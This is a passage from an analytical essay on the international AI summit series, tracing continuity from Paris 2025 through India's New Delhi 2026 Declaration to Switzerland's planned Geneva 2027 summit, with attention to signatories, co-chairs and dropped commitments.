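The Paris summit set fairly concrete tasks. Nine countries, among them France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded the platform for public interest AI to support shared data, open software and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on jobs. Much of this work had an organisation attached from the start, unlike the Seoul thresholds. But nearly all of it was new, and a government that had spent the previous nine months on Seoul's tasks would have found few items in the statement on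 which to report progress.

Unlike the leaders in Seoul, the signatories did not name the next summit in the series, although India had offered to host it. They looked forward to following up on their commitments at four other events: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit.

### Two governments decline to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom took part in Paris, but neither signed the statement. Reuters reported that the American government did not immediately give a reason. A spokesperson for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

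Parliament got a fuller answer two weeks later, when the minister Lord Vallance (2025) said in a written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government agreed with much of the declaration. But it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the text did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Clark (2025) added in a March reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that Britain had worked hard on the wording but had not reached agreement on every part. She said Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on work.

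The Asia Business Daily gave a simpler explanation, that both governments saw the declaration as regulatory. This may be right about Washington, but it fits the British answers poorly. British ministers complained that the text was unclear about governance and weak on security, which does not obviously mean they wanted less of either. Their answers are vague enough to allow for other motives, such as wanting to stay close to the Americans, but neither answer gives evidence of this.

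The timetable cannot have helped the negotiations. European Union member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and had a final version by 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Donald Trump took office on 20 January, so his administration came in partway through drafting that had begun under its predecessor. By the time the leaders met, a British amendment would have meant reopening wording that the Union's 27 members had already discussed. Starmer's spokesperson still described discussions as "ongoing" on the last day.

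### What the British refusal means

Britain founded the series and co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul, but declined to sign the main text at the next one, in Paris. Labour had replaced the Conservatives between the two summits, in July 2024. Sunak and Donelan had treated the summits as their own project, a personal commitment of the kind that ends when a government loses an election. Starmer's ministers had no earlier declaration of their own to defend.

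But the new ministers still associated Britain with the series. Vallance and Clark both called Britain an "active and eager participant" in all future summits and recalled in the same sentence that the summits had started at Bletchley Park. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd (2026) still counted Britain among the leading contributors to the series in another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. The ministers' objection on national security is also closer to the original agenda than most of the Paris statement is. Britain arguably stood aside because the summit had moved away from the Bletchley Park agenda, but two careful sentences about security are weak evidence of that motive.

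Britain's lack of a formal role in Paris probably also made it easier to refuse to sign the declaration. A co-host sees the first draft and can negotiate over its structure, and it would look foolish if it then refused to sign the declaration of its own summit, so it has both the means and a strong incentive to find a compromise. Britain could comment on a French text and then decide whether to sign, and it risked little by refusing.

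South Korea, however, signed despite having no more of a formal role than Britain, so the lack of a shared host cannot by itself explain Britain's refusal. Both governments that declined had changed hands since Seoul, which looks like the more important cause. Co-hosting would not have prevented either election, but it might have made the new British government more reluctant to reject work its officials had helped to write.

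### Who signed

Even without those two, the Paris statement had more than twice as many signatories as the Seoul texts. The AI Action Summit (2025) list on the Canadian prime minister's website has 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Brazil, China and Ireland, the three countries that had signed at Bletchley Park but not at the co-hosted Seoul summit, all signed in Paris, which had no host in common with Seoul.

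Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement but, like Britain and the United States, are missing from the list of signatories to the Paris statement.

Of the 58 countries, 34 had signed neither earlier text, but 21 of those belong to the European Union, which had already signed on behalf of the whole bloc. That leaves only 13 newcomers, including Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay. This is still a real expansion for a series that began with 28 governments, and more of the newcomers were from Africa and Asia than from rich countries.

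### The argument over the wider agenda

Before the summit opened, Lucia Velasco, the first author of the Oxford Martin memo, made the main case against the change in *The AI Summit Series*. Velasco argued that each summit had broadened the agenda and so made the series harder to distinguish from other meetings. Senior politicians and company heads cannot attend every event on AI. If they see no clear difference between this one and the G20 or the AI for Good summit, they will send somebody junior or nobody. Those who do come can follow only one or two of five tracks closely.

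Velasco argues that hosts can build on each other's work more easily when the subject stays the same. A poorer host in particular cannot staff five tracks and also check what became of the last five, and promises on unrelated subjects pile up faster than anyone can track them. The Paris statement supports this in one respect, since two of the four events it entrusted with the follow-up, the UNESCO forum and AI for Good, belong to series that Velasco had listed as competitors for the same people's time.

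Other critics were more concerned about the topics that the new subjects displaced. Krishnamurthy reported in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration*, published in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, that discussion of AI's risks had been sidelined. A South Korean regulator drew a similar conclusion in MLex's *Focus of AI discussion shifting away from extreme-risk warnings*, but did not necessarily regret the change.

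The French organisers thought the earlier summits had been too narrow, especially in whom they included. According to their press kit, only seven countries, including France, take part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 take part in none. Bouverot wrote that people consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. More than 700 people joined the working groups, and the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. The wider consultation also responded to campaigners who had felt left out at Bletchley Park.

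Some supporters welcomed the weaker focus on risk. An article published by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, conceded that the statement was modest and lacked two key signatures, but called the summit a success that had clarified the debate. Dennis and colleagues, whose priority was progress on safety, accepted that the broader agenda made room for important questions about sharing AI's benefits and brought in emerging powers such as India.

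The French have the stronger argument about participation. A government with no large AI company can contribute little on testing thresholds for the most advanced models, but much on jobs, languages and access to computing power. It is less clear that the summit had to drop severe risks to include such governments. China and Brazil had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of misuse and loss of control, so such warnings do not in themselves stop countries from signing. Adding a paragraph on thresholds to the Paris statement might have lost it a few signatures, or none.

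Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks. The first would deal with advanced AI, and a core group of countries would set its agenda from summit to summit. The second, based on the French example, would be open to many more governments and to whatever themes the host preferred. A new host could then widen the second track without changing the first. Velasco also suggested joint working groups that would continue from one summit to the next.

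The Paris group on global governance shows why it might be useful for an official from the next host country to co-chair a working group. Its 29 member states met for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its chairs, Abhishek Singh and Verdier. The members compiled a review of existing governance initiatives from what the organisations running them had declared, but had neither the capacity nor the authority to check it. The group's rapporteurs therefore decided not to publish the review and left it with the members, the international organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact. The chairs hoped that future summits would build on the work. A host from outside the group would have had to ask for the review, but India already had it because Singh was a senior official in its Ministry of Electronics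 and Information Technology.

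## Paris to New Delhi: India co-chairs before it hosts

### A late invitation

India was working on the Paris summit months before anyone announced it as co-chair. The governance group led by Singh and Verdier began meeting around the summer of 2024. But that year a French envoy, Montchalin, promised India only an invitation, ThePrint reported. On 12 December the French presidency told journalists that it had invited 90 countries. It called India "a very important country" and said the two governments were working closely together, but the agency story in Lokmat Times, *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024), does not mention a co-chair.

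French minister Clara Chappaz announced the co-chairing arrangement after a cabinet meeting on 15 January 2025, according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). India's foreign ministry confirmed on 24 January that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair and that India had accepted, as NDTV's *PM Modi To Participate As Co-Chair At AI Summit In France* (2025) reported. The summit opened seventeen days later.

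The two governments may have agreed in private before then. But France had outlined its five workstreams by October, and European Union member states discussed a draft of the final statement the day before Chappaz spoke. A co-chair who joins at that stage can add to a summit's standing but has little left to design. If India shaped the content of the Paris summit, it probably did so mostly through the steering committee and the working groups, where it was one of many governments.

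On the first evening of the summit, Macron said that he and Modi had wanted to preside together because they both believed in AI that serves humanity (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He also spoke of their "co-leadership" in delivering an inclusive message, though he devoted most of the speech to €109 billion of planned investment in France. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, saw the invitation as a product of the two countries' wider partnership. Modi had been guest of honour at the Bastille Day parade in 2023, their ministries had then signed an agreement on digital cooperation, and Macron had attended India's Republic Day six months after the parade.

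Modi presented the partnership as a natural sequel to the International Solar Alliance, which the two countries lead together, and used the platform to call for wider access to AI in poorer countries. Amber Sinha of the online magazine Tech Policy Press was more critical, arguing in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* (2025) that Modi's government seeks to chair international meetings as "prestige projects" that let it show off India's digital systems. These motives are compatible, and none of them has much to do with continuity between summits.

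In his address on 11 February, Modi offered to host the next summit. France welcomed the offer, according to a joint statement published the next day by the Embassy of India in Paris (2025). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said the summit would take place later that year, according to Odisha Bytes, but India held it in February 2026. There is no public evidence that Macron offered the next summit along with the co-chair's seat. South Korea and France had both become hosts without co-chairing first, so India did not need to co-chair in order to host.

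### Ceremony and work

The ceremonial part of India's role is the best documented. According to PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website, Modi attended Macron's dinner for leaders and, at Macron's invitation, gave the opening address at the plenary session the next day. He also gave a concluding address. The AI Action Summit statement has the words "Co-chaired by France and India" at the top.

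Evidence of India's practical work as co-chair is thinner. Apart from Singh's work on governance, the fullest account is *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India. It covers two meetings between Indian and French officials and experts. Singh and the French consul general chaired the first, a closed-door meeting in Bengaluru on 25 January titled "Roadmap for the AI Action Summit 2025". The programme allowed 55 minutes for six objectives, including a unified approach to global AI governance. The second meeting, at Sciences Po university in Paris, was an official side event on the summit's opening day, too late to influence the text.

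The Bengaluru programme suggests that its organisers knew the draft Paris statement. They planned to discuss what AI would mean for "the workplace, training, and education", and the Paris signatories wanted to anticipate what it would mean for "workplaces, training and education". Both texts also pair digital divides with market concentration. They are too similar for this to be an accident, but the similarity does not show who wrote the words first, and India might have received the draft anyway through its seat on the steering committee. The organisers also proposed a database of AI incidents, which is not in the Paris statement.

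Two days after the summit, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote on LinkedIn that India had "played a pivotal role" in shaping the leaders' statement, according to Daily Excelsior's *India played pivotal role in shaping Paris AI summit leaders' statement*. Officials often make such claims after a summit. Without a draft or an account from another delegation, the evidence shows only that India had the opportunity to influence the text and that its minister was pleased with the result.

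The French organisers did not talk about India's contribution in the same way. At the parliamentary hearing on 5 February, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, an opposition member, Christelle D'Intorni, described the summit as co-organised with India. Bouverot did not respond to this description, and she mentioned no Indian role in organising the summit during the two-hour hearing. She was there to answer questions about French policy, so her silence is not conclusive. But Modi seems to have agreed that France was the organiser, since in the joint statement he congratulated Macron on "France's successful organization" of the summit.

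Most of that statement concerns other matters, such as submarines, nuclear energy and student exchanges. On AI, the two leaders launched a bilateral roadmap and welcomed places for Indian start-ups at Station F, a business incubator in Paris. They also signed a separate declaration that AI norms should reflect democratic values, as The Tribune reported. They could have agreed on all this during an ordinary state visit. Only two points concern the summit series. Both governments recognised Bletchley Park and Seoul as milestones, and France welcomed India as the next host.

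India's role as co-chair was thus closer to presiding than to organising, unlike Britain's in Seoul. Its officials still saw from the inside how a summit was prepared. Singh also headed the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme behind the New Delhi summit, so he was well placed to know what the Paris summit had left unfinished.

### French help with New Delhi

France had no title at the New Delhi summit as a whole but stayed involved in the preparations. In 2025 a French team visited Delhi for talks that covered the coming summit, according to StratNews Global's *India-France Review Ties, Firm Up Agenda For Key AI Summit Next Year*. In November Bouverot, who had led work on the Paris summit's content, co-chaired a third policy roundtable in Bengaluru, as IndBiz's *India-France hold third AI policy roundtable ahead of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025) reported. Her presence meant the Indian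 organisers could directly consult someone who remembered how France had run its summit.

In December, the two countries' missions to the United Nations held an event in New York called "From Action to Impact" (Jayaraman, *India and France Host United Nations Event*). The title combined the names of the Paris and Indian summits. The French development agency (AFD) then planned a meeting in Paris to help prepare the working group on economic growth and social good and, according to its *AI Summit Pre-Event in Paris* (2026), to showcase French AI initiatives. France also co-chaired the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency.

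An outgoing host can therefore help its successor without becoming a co-host. Some of this help probably grew out of the ties France and India had strengthened in Paris. But the two governments were also celebrating a joint "Year of Innovation" in 2026 and met regularly on defence, energy and space, so their officials would have been in touch anyway. A departing host with weaker ties to its successor might have offered little help.

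India also kept the French method of preparing a summit through working groups, but according to the Carnegie Endowment it chaired all seven groups itself, alongside foreign co-chairs. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* found that, across the series, the summits had lacked coherent procedures and had given civil society and academics only a limited part in setting the agenda.

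### Five workstreams and seven themes

India organised its summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "chakras", or themes. The table below compares the themes, as they appear in the New Delhi Declaration, with the five Paris workstreams.

| Paris workstream | Counterpart in New Delhi | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Democratizing AI resources; economic growth and social good | Renamed and split in two |
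| Future of work | Human capital | Renamed and narrowed to skills |
| Innovation and culture | Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Innovation kept in the title, culture dropped |
| Trust in AI | Secure and trusted AI | Kept |
| Global governance | None | Dropped |
| None, though energy use was a priority in the statement | Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Raised to a theme |
| None, though a scientific conference preceded the summit | Science | New as a theme |
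| None, though reducing digital divides was a priority in the statement | Access for social empowerment | Raised to a theme |

Four of the five workstreams have some sort of successor, but this is weak evidence of continuity, because the titles are broad and a summit on AI in 2026 could hardly have avoided jobs, trust or access. Changes within a theme are more informative. In Paris, the signatories wanted observatories to study how AI affects work, and they mentioned working conditions and dialogue between employers and workers. In New Delhi, the section on human capital is about preparing workers for AI through education, training and reskilling, and the agenda no longer included studying whether AI was good for them.

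Trust remained a theme in the New Delhi Declaration, but it covered less than it had in the Paris statement. The governments in New Delhi recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but did not mention disinformation, which the Paris statement had covered. The Declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The governments came closest to addressing severe risks when they noted that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important".

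Global governance is the most striking omission because an Indian official had co-chaired the Paris group on the subject. The word "governance" is missing too. France had dropped the Seoul ministers' risk thresholds although it knew about them, and India did much the same with the subject of its best-documented work in Paris. Co-chairing had given India the knowledge to continue that work but did not keep governance on the agenda.

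India may have taken its three principles from the Paris summit, but it could also have found the words elsewhere. The title of the Paris statement refers to "People and the Planet", and its signatories cited an earlier French initiative, the Paris Pact for People and the Planet. Macron also spoke repeatedly of progress in his speech on the first evening. However, "People" and "Planet" were already headings in the joint statement by India and France of February 2025, above sections on subjects such as student mobility and nuclear energy. The phrase is also common in development policy, and the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development is organised around people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership.

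A year later the two leaders combined their slogans in a joint statement, committing themselves to AI serving "people, public interest, planet and the progress of our peoples" (PMIndia, 2026). The wording places the French theme of public interest among the three Indian principles, but leaves unclear whose agenda it was.

### From aspiration to impact

Krishnan said that the new framework would move discussions beyond aspiration towards "measurable, real-world impact", according to the Northeast Herald. This implies that earlier summits had produced more talk than results. France had made a similar claim when it called its meeting the AI Action Summit and promised "concrete actions". Each new host thus had a reason to present the previous summit's results as only a starting point.

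Krishnan also traced the themes to India's own consultations, which included more than 600 responses from citizens, contributions from over 500 organisations, and brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris. In this account, Paris was one of several places where India had asked for ideas. This may be accurate, but a government that wants its summit to look original would also rather credit its citizens than the previous host.

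In their joint statement, India and France gave Paris more credit, saying that the New Delhi summit had "built on the progress made" there. Paris, which India had co-chaired, was the only earlier summit they mentioned. Their statement a year earlier had also mentioned Bletchley Park and Seoul.

The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), names no earlier summit. On the four grades of carry-over, the commitments from Bletchley Park and Seoul went from mentioned in Paris to dropped in New Delhi, even though India had co-chaired the Paris summit. The Declaration's closing paragraph is also hard to reconcile with Krishnan's claim, because in it the endorsers look forward to translating "these aspirations into concrete actions", which is roughly where the Paris summit was meant to start.

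### What became of the Paris initiatives

India had joined several of the projects launched in Paris. It backed Current AI, the public interest platform. The Atlantic Council reported that the platform had $400 million from public and private sources. Inc42's *India To Host Next AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that India and nine other countries had endorsed a charter on AI in the public interest. India also joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France led with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology.

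A co-chair that had joined these projects could have used its own summit to review what they had achieved, but nothing in the Declaration suggests that India did so. The table below compares some of the Paris initiatives with the New Delhi text on the same subjects.

| Begun or supported in Paris | Nearest item in the New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI platform | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, and a Global AI Impact Commons for sharing successful uses |
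| Observatory on AI's energy use | Voluntary principles on resilient and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |
| Network of observatories on jobs | Voluntary principles on reskilling, and a playbook on workforce development |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | None |

All the items in the right-hand column deal with familiar problems under new names. India had sat on the Paris working groups and could have added a sentence on Current AI or the energy observatory without upsetting anyone in Paris, but it produced its own charter and platforms instead. A new initiative gives a host something to announce, and Tallberg's account of chairs suggests why that is more attractive than reporting progress on someone else's initiative.

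The Paris projects may have continued even though the Declaration did not mention them. Current AI had its own funding, and the International Energy Agency backed the energy observatory. The French government also listed tools that needed no further summit, including a comparison of the energy performance of more than 200 AI models. These projects could report to their funders and members, so a mention in New Delhi would have been mostly a courtesy.

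The risk is greater with the new Indian platforms, which are similar enough to the Paris ones to compete with them. A ministry in a small country may now have to choose whether to put its dataset on the public interest platform, in the Global AI Impact Commons or in another New Delhi collection. If both sets of projects need the same officials and data, a summit that starts new projects instead of continuing the old ones can weaken the previous summit's work, even if no one criticises that work.

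### The Declaration and its endorsers

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it. The Declaration has a short section on each of the seven themes. Most sections first describe the benefits of AI or of cooperation and then refer to a platform, a set of principles or a handbook. For example, the scientific section introduces a network of institutions that would pool their AI research capabilities, and the security section introduces a Trusted AI Commons of shared tools, benchmarks and good practices.

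The governments committed to very little in the New Delhi statement. They "take note" six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement. A government that takes note of a charter acknowledges that it exists but does not have to adopt it. Separately, AI companies voluntarily committed to study how people use AI and to test it in more languages.

Nolan's first count was 88 countries and international organisations. The ministry's list has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. That is 32 more countries than in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the Declaration, as did China. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, and so are Israel and Iran.

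Such a list is a diplomatic success for the host, but it is also to be expected for a text that requires almost nothing of anyone. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, told Nolan that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that these subjects were not included in the official outcome.

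### Why more governments signed

Continuity is the weakest explanation for the wider support. The Declaration does not mention the earlier summits, so a government could endorse it without accepting anything agreed at them. Djibouti, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, the Vatican and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but not in New Delhi. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had signed at the first two summits but not in Paris, and all but Türkiye signed in New Delhi. Given these changes, each text seems to have attracted its own supporters.

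The existing series of summits gave governments a reason to attend in New Delhi, and India's year as co-chair may have helped it bring them there. Modi had met many of the leaders in Paris, where he sat next to the American vice president, JD Vance. Such contacts can increase attendance, but they do not explain why a government that refused to sign one summit's declaration would endorse the next one.

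The focus on development probably mattered more to poorer countries. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all endorsed the Declaration, and none had signed in Paris. They may have liked the emphasis on access and skills, but they are also India's neighbours and might have come to an Indian summit on almost any subject. India had given access its own theme, but the Paris signatories had already put "AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" first among their priorities. South Africa and Thailand, which might also have welcomed the emphasis on access, did not endorse the Declaration.

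The softer wording of the New Delhi Declaration best explains the return of the United States and the United Kingdom. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, called for protection of human rights and gender equality, and wanted to avoid market concentration. None of this is in the New Delhi text. Its endorsers promised to respect "national sovereignty" and described most of the new initiatives as voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech, but the Declaration gave him no reason to object to it.

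Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, which it found lacking on governance and security, yet the New Delhi Declaration has no section on governance and presumably less on security than Britain wanted. By the same standard, ministers should have refused again. They may have judged that a text with so few obligations did not need to be clear, or they may have wanted to avoid a second refusal, especially once Washington was ready to sign. The public sources cited here do not include Britain's reasons for endorsing the declaration. Its softer wording can explain why signing was easy, but not why Britain no longer objected to the omissions.

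Washington also had other business with India, which joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit. That would have made it awkward for Washington to publicly refuse to endorse the host's declaration. The softer wording could have worked alongside this motive, because goodwill is more useful to a host when guests don't have to give up anything important.

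### A French agenda or an Indian one?

Some policymakers at the New Delhi summit told Nolan that it was a natural progression from Paris, which had begun to shift attention from governance to commerce. Both hosts used their summits to attract investment. Macron announced €109 billion for France, and Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for India over two years. But India could have recognized the publicity value of investment without co-chairing the Paris summit, so this similarity is weak evidence that co-chairing created continuity.

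India's agenda also predates its role in Paris. In 2023, when India held the G20 presidency, the group endorsed a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation, according to Inc42. That year India also hosted the Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments, whose participants stressed fair access to the resources needed for AI research. Access and innovation then became central to the New Delhi summit. France had included both in its programme, but the overlap may reflect a shared interest rather than one government's influence on the other.

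Parts of Modi's opening address in Paris read like an early outline of the New Delhi themes. He said that developing countries lacked computing power, talent, data and money, and called for technology to become more democratic. He wanted governments to invest in reskilling workers and asked for AI models that used data and energy efficiently. A year later, the New Delhi themes included democratizing resources, human capital and efficiency. Sinha noticed these signs at the time and predicted in March 2025 that India would steer the next summit towards innovation, investment and access. The forecast was good, and Sinha could make it largely from India's own record.

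The address therefore supports the view that co-chairing gave India an early platform, though it does not prove that India needed one. India would probably have chosen similar themes if Modi had spoken in Paris as an ordinary guest, and Krishnan's consultations would have produced plenty of support for them. Co-chairing added a prominent place to introduce the themes and a closer relationship with the French officials who had just run a summit. The evidence that France passed its agenda to India is weaker, because India kept the broad subjects it already cared about and replaced most of the French projects with its own.

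The exception is governance, which disappeared from the Declaration even though it was as much an Indian priority as a French one. In Paris Modi had called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards", and Singh had spent months trying to find common ground on the subject with his French colleague. The omission is hard to explain whether India inherited a French agenda or promoted its own. A better explanation may be that India wanted American support, since a section on global governance was the one most likely to stop the United States from signing.

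## New Delhi to Geneva: many co-chairs, then a Swiss–Emirati pair

### Fourteen places in the working groups

India co-chaired the Paris summit but appointed no co-chair for its own. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists a co-chair each for Seoul and Paris but none for New Delhi. Instead, India planned in November 2025 for each of its seven working groups to have an Indian chair and two foreign co-chairs. The co-chair posts were divided unevenly among the other past and future hosts.

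| Government | Summit | Role in India's plan |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Bletchley Park, 2023 | None |
| South Korea | Seoul, 2024 | None |
| France | Paris, 2025 | Co-chair of the group on resilience, innovation and efficiency |
| Switzerland | Geneva, 2027 | Co-chair of another group |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | Co-chair of the same group as France |

Britain and South Korea, which had run the two summits that dealt most with severe risks, may have declined a place as co-chairs, or India may not have offered them one. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the safety group. Japan, unlike Brazil, had signed the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, but the plan did not reappear in the New Delhi Declaration.

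India drew up its list three months before the summit, and some names may have changed. France did co-chair its group, and in December 2025 Swiss officials said their own co-chairing was under way. The work started late. India had chosen Bengaluru for the French and Emirati group, and Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* dates the meeting there to 20 January 2026, less than four weeks before the summit opened.

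According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, more than 100 countries took part through the groups. The Declaration is the best guide to what the groups produced. In it, the theme that France and the Emirates shared led to voluntary principles and a playbook, and the safety theme led to a collection of shared tools. It is unclear how much of this the foreign co-chairs wrote, since an Indian official chaired every group.

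A government that co-chairs one of seven groups learns how the host runs a group, but not necessarily how it chose its guests or negotiated the final text, which are the things a future host most needs to know. India's arrangement did bring in officials from the previous host and the next two, which no single co-chair could have done. In November 2025, however, nobody had publicly confirmed Switzerland or the Emirates as a host, so the sequence may have been less carefully planned than it looks. For Switzerland, at least, the seat was part of a campaign to become a host.

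### How Switzerland got the summit

The fullest account of the Swiss campaign is in drafts written in 2025 for the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, by UVEK, the department responsible for communications, and EDA, the foreign ministry. The drafts became public under Switzerland's transparency law as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), together with a budget and a brochure for sponsors. Ministers may have changed the drafts, but they are franker than the press releases.

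Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of UVEK, first expressed Swiss interest at Bletchley Park in 2023 and again in Paris. In the first draft, from May 2025, the departments noted that no formal procedure existed for choosing a host. They thought an informal one had developed, with "a kind of troika" of the previous, current and next hosts. By December they took the simpler view that the host of each summit had a say in where the next one took place, so India would decide on 2027. They described talks with India and with countries that supported the Swiss bid, but no approach to France as the previous host, so they did not seem to think the previous host had much influence, even if a troika existed.

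The departments also wrote that they had been in close contact since December 2024 with the Indian officials responsible for the New Delhi summit. That contact began two months before Modi publicly offered to host it. Either officials already expected India to host next, or the Swiss were talking to people who were only later given responsibility for the summit. In the first case, India's succession would have been at least partly settled before it co-chaired the Paris summit.

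On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council publicly declared its interest in hosting the 2027 summit and instructed the two departments to work with India on the preparations. In December the departments had "certain positive signals" from India but no official promise, and they knew that other countries, which they did not name, also wanted to host. They were pressing India through several channels and supporting its own summit, for example by co-chairing a working group and planning a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The draft budget set aside 130,000 Swiss francs for securing the 2027 summit, including 50,000 for a stand in New Delhi.

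The departments gave potential sponsors a different reason for helping India, writing in the brochure that Switzerland was already involved in the New Delhi preparations in order to ensure continuity. Both reasons can be true. A Swiss official who co-chairs an Indian working group learns just as much whether the aim is to win the right to host the next summit or to preserve institutional memory.

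But when the current host picks its successor, candidates have a reason to be helpful and praise the host's themes, and none to ask what became of earlier promises. Once chosen, the successor no longer needs to please the host. Any influence India gained over Geneva in this way was therefore strongest before February 2026, when the Swiss had not yet decided what their summit would be about.

The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that on 28 January 2026 ministers confirmed the funding was secure and the departments had completed the preparations in close collaboration with India. The ministers left the final decision on hosting to the New Delhi summit. There, on 19 February, President Parmelin told a session of leaders and ministers, with Modi present, that Switzerland was "ready to host the next summit in Geneva", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world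 summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### An Emirati co-chair, according to the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit "alongside the Swiss Confederation" and host its own summit a year later, according to the Emirati state news agency's announcement, which Sharjah 24 published as *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). The agency took the two roles as a sign of international trust in the country's "balanced approach" to innovation and regulation. It did not mention any commitment from an earlier summit that the Emirates wanted to pursue.

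The Abu Dhabi Media Office was more cautious. After Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed met Parmelin in New Delhi, it reported that the crown prince appreciated Switzerland's "interest in partnering with the UAE" to host the 2027 summit, which is less than an agreement to co-chair it.

Swiss officials have been more cautious still. Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the Emirates. *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, from the Indian news site BOOM, goes slightly further, reporting that he described them as a partner for the Geneva meeting. The Swiss government's official release of the same day, *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026), names the two Swiss departments as the summit's organisers. It mentions the crown prince only among the people Parmelin talked to, after the leaders of Estonia and Finland and the British deputy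 prime minister.

The next day Thomas Schneider, a senior official at the Swiss communications office, gave a long speech in New Delhi about the road to Geneva. The published version, *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026), thanks India, promises cooperation with "all countries and all stakeholders" and does not mention the Emirates. In August, the Federal Council set out its plans for the summit and did not mention the Emirates either. On 5 October, Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland was still "exploring how cooperation with key partners could be structured", and India was the only key partner he named (Free Press Journal, *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*, 2026).

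None of these Swiss statements uses the word "co-chair", but that does not prove the Emirati claim wrong. France announced India as co-chair less than four weeks before the Paris summit, and by that standard the Swiss still have plenty of time. The August announcement was also mainly about who would do the work inside the Swiss administration. But the Korean and British governments both described Seoul as a joint project within a week of announcing it, and the Swiss have had more than nine months to do the same. Parmelin's remark in October suggests that the two governments agreed in February to give the Emirates a visible part and left the size of that part for later.

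Whatever title they are given, the Emirates do not look like a co-host. In 2025 the departments planned to cover the costs from their own budgets and from sponsors, approaching Swiss sponsors first. Neither draft names a foreign government as a partner, and the later cost estimate does not mention an Emirati contribution. If the Emirates pay for nothing and have no staff on the Swiss project team, their position will be much like India's in Paris.

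The partnership is also slightly awkward. In the May 2025 draft, UVEK and EDA argued that Geneva needed the summit partly because other places were competing with it as a centre of digital governance. They named the Gulf region in particular, where governments were trying to attract international organisations to their cities. The Emirates may have been a rival candidate for 2027, in which case the co-chair's seat and the 2028 summit could have been a compromise, but this is a guess that nothing in the drafts confirms.

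If the plan holds, the Emirates will have co-chaired both a working group in New Delhi and the Geneva summit before hosting the next one. They will have had longer to prepare than any earlier host, with two summits in which to build support for their own themes.

### The plan for Geneva

The Swiss Federal Council made its main decisions about the summit on 12 August 2026, according to its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She coordinates the project and is to bring in prominent participants and suggest possible results, while UVEK leads the preparatory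 work. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, after a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the communications office BAKOM.

#### A cheaper summit

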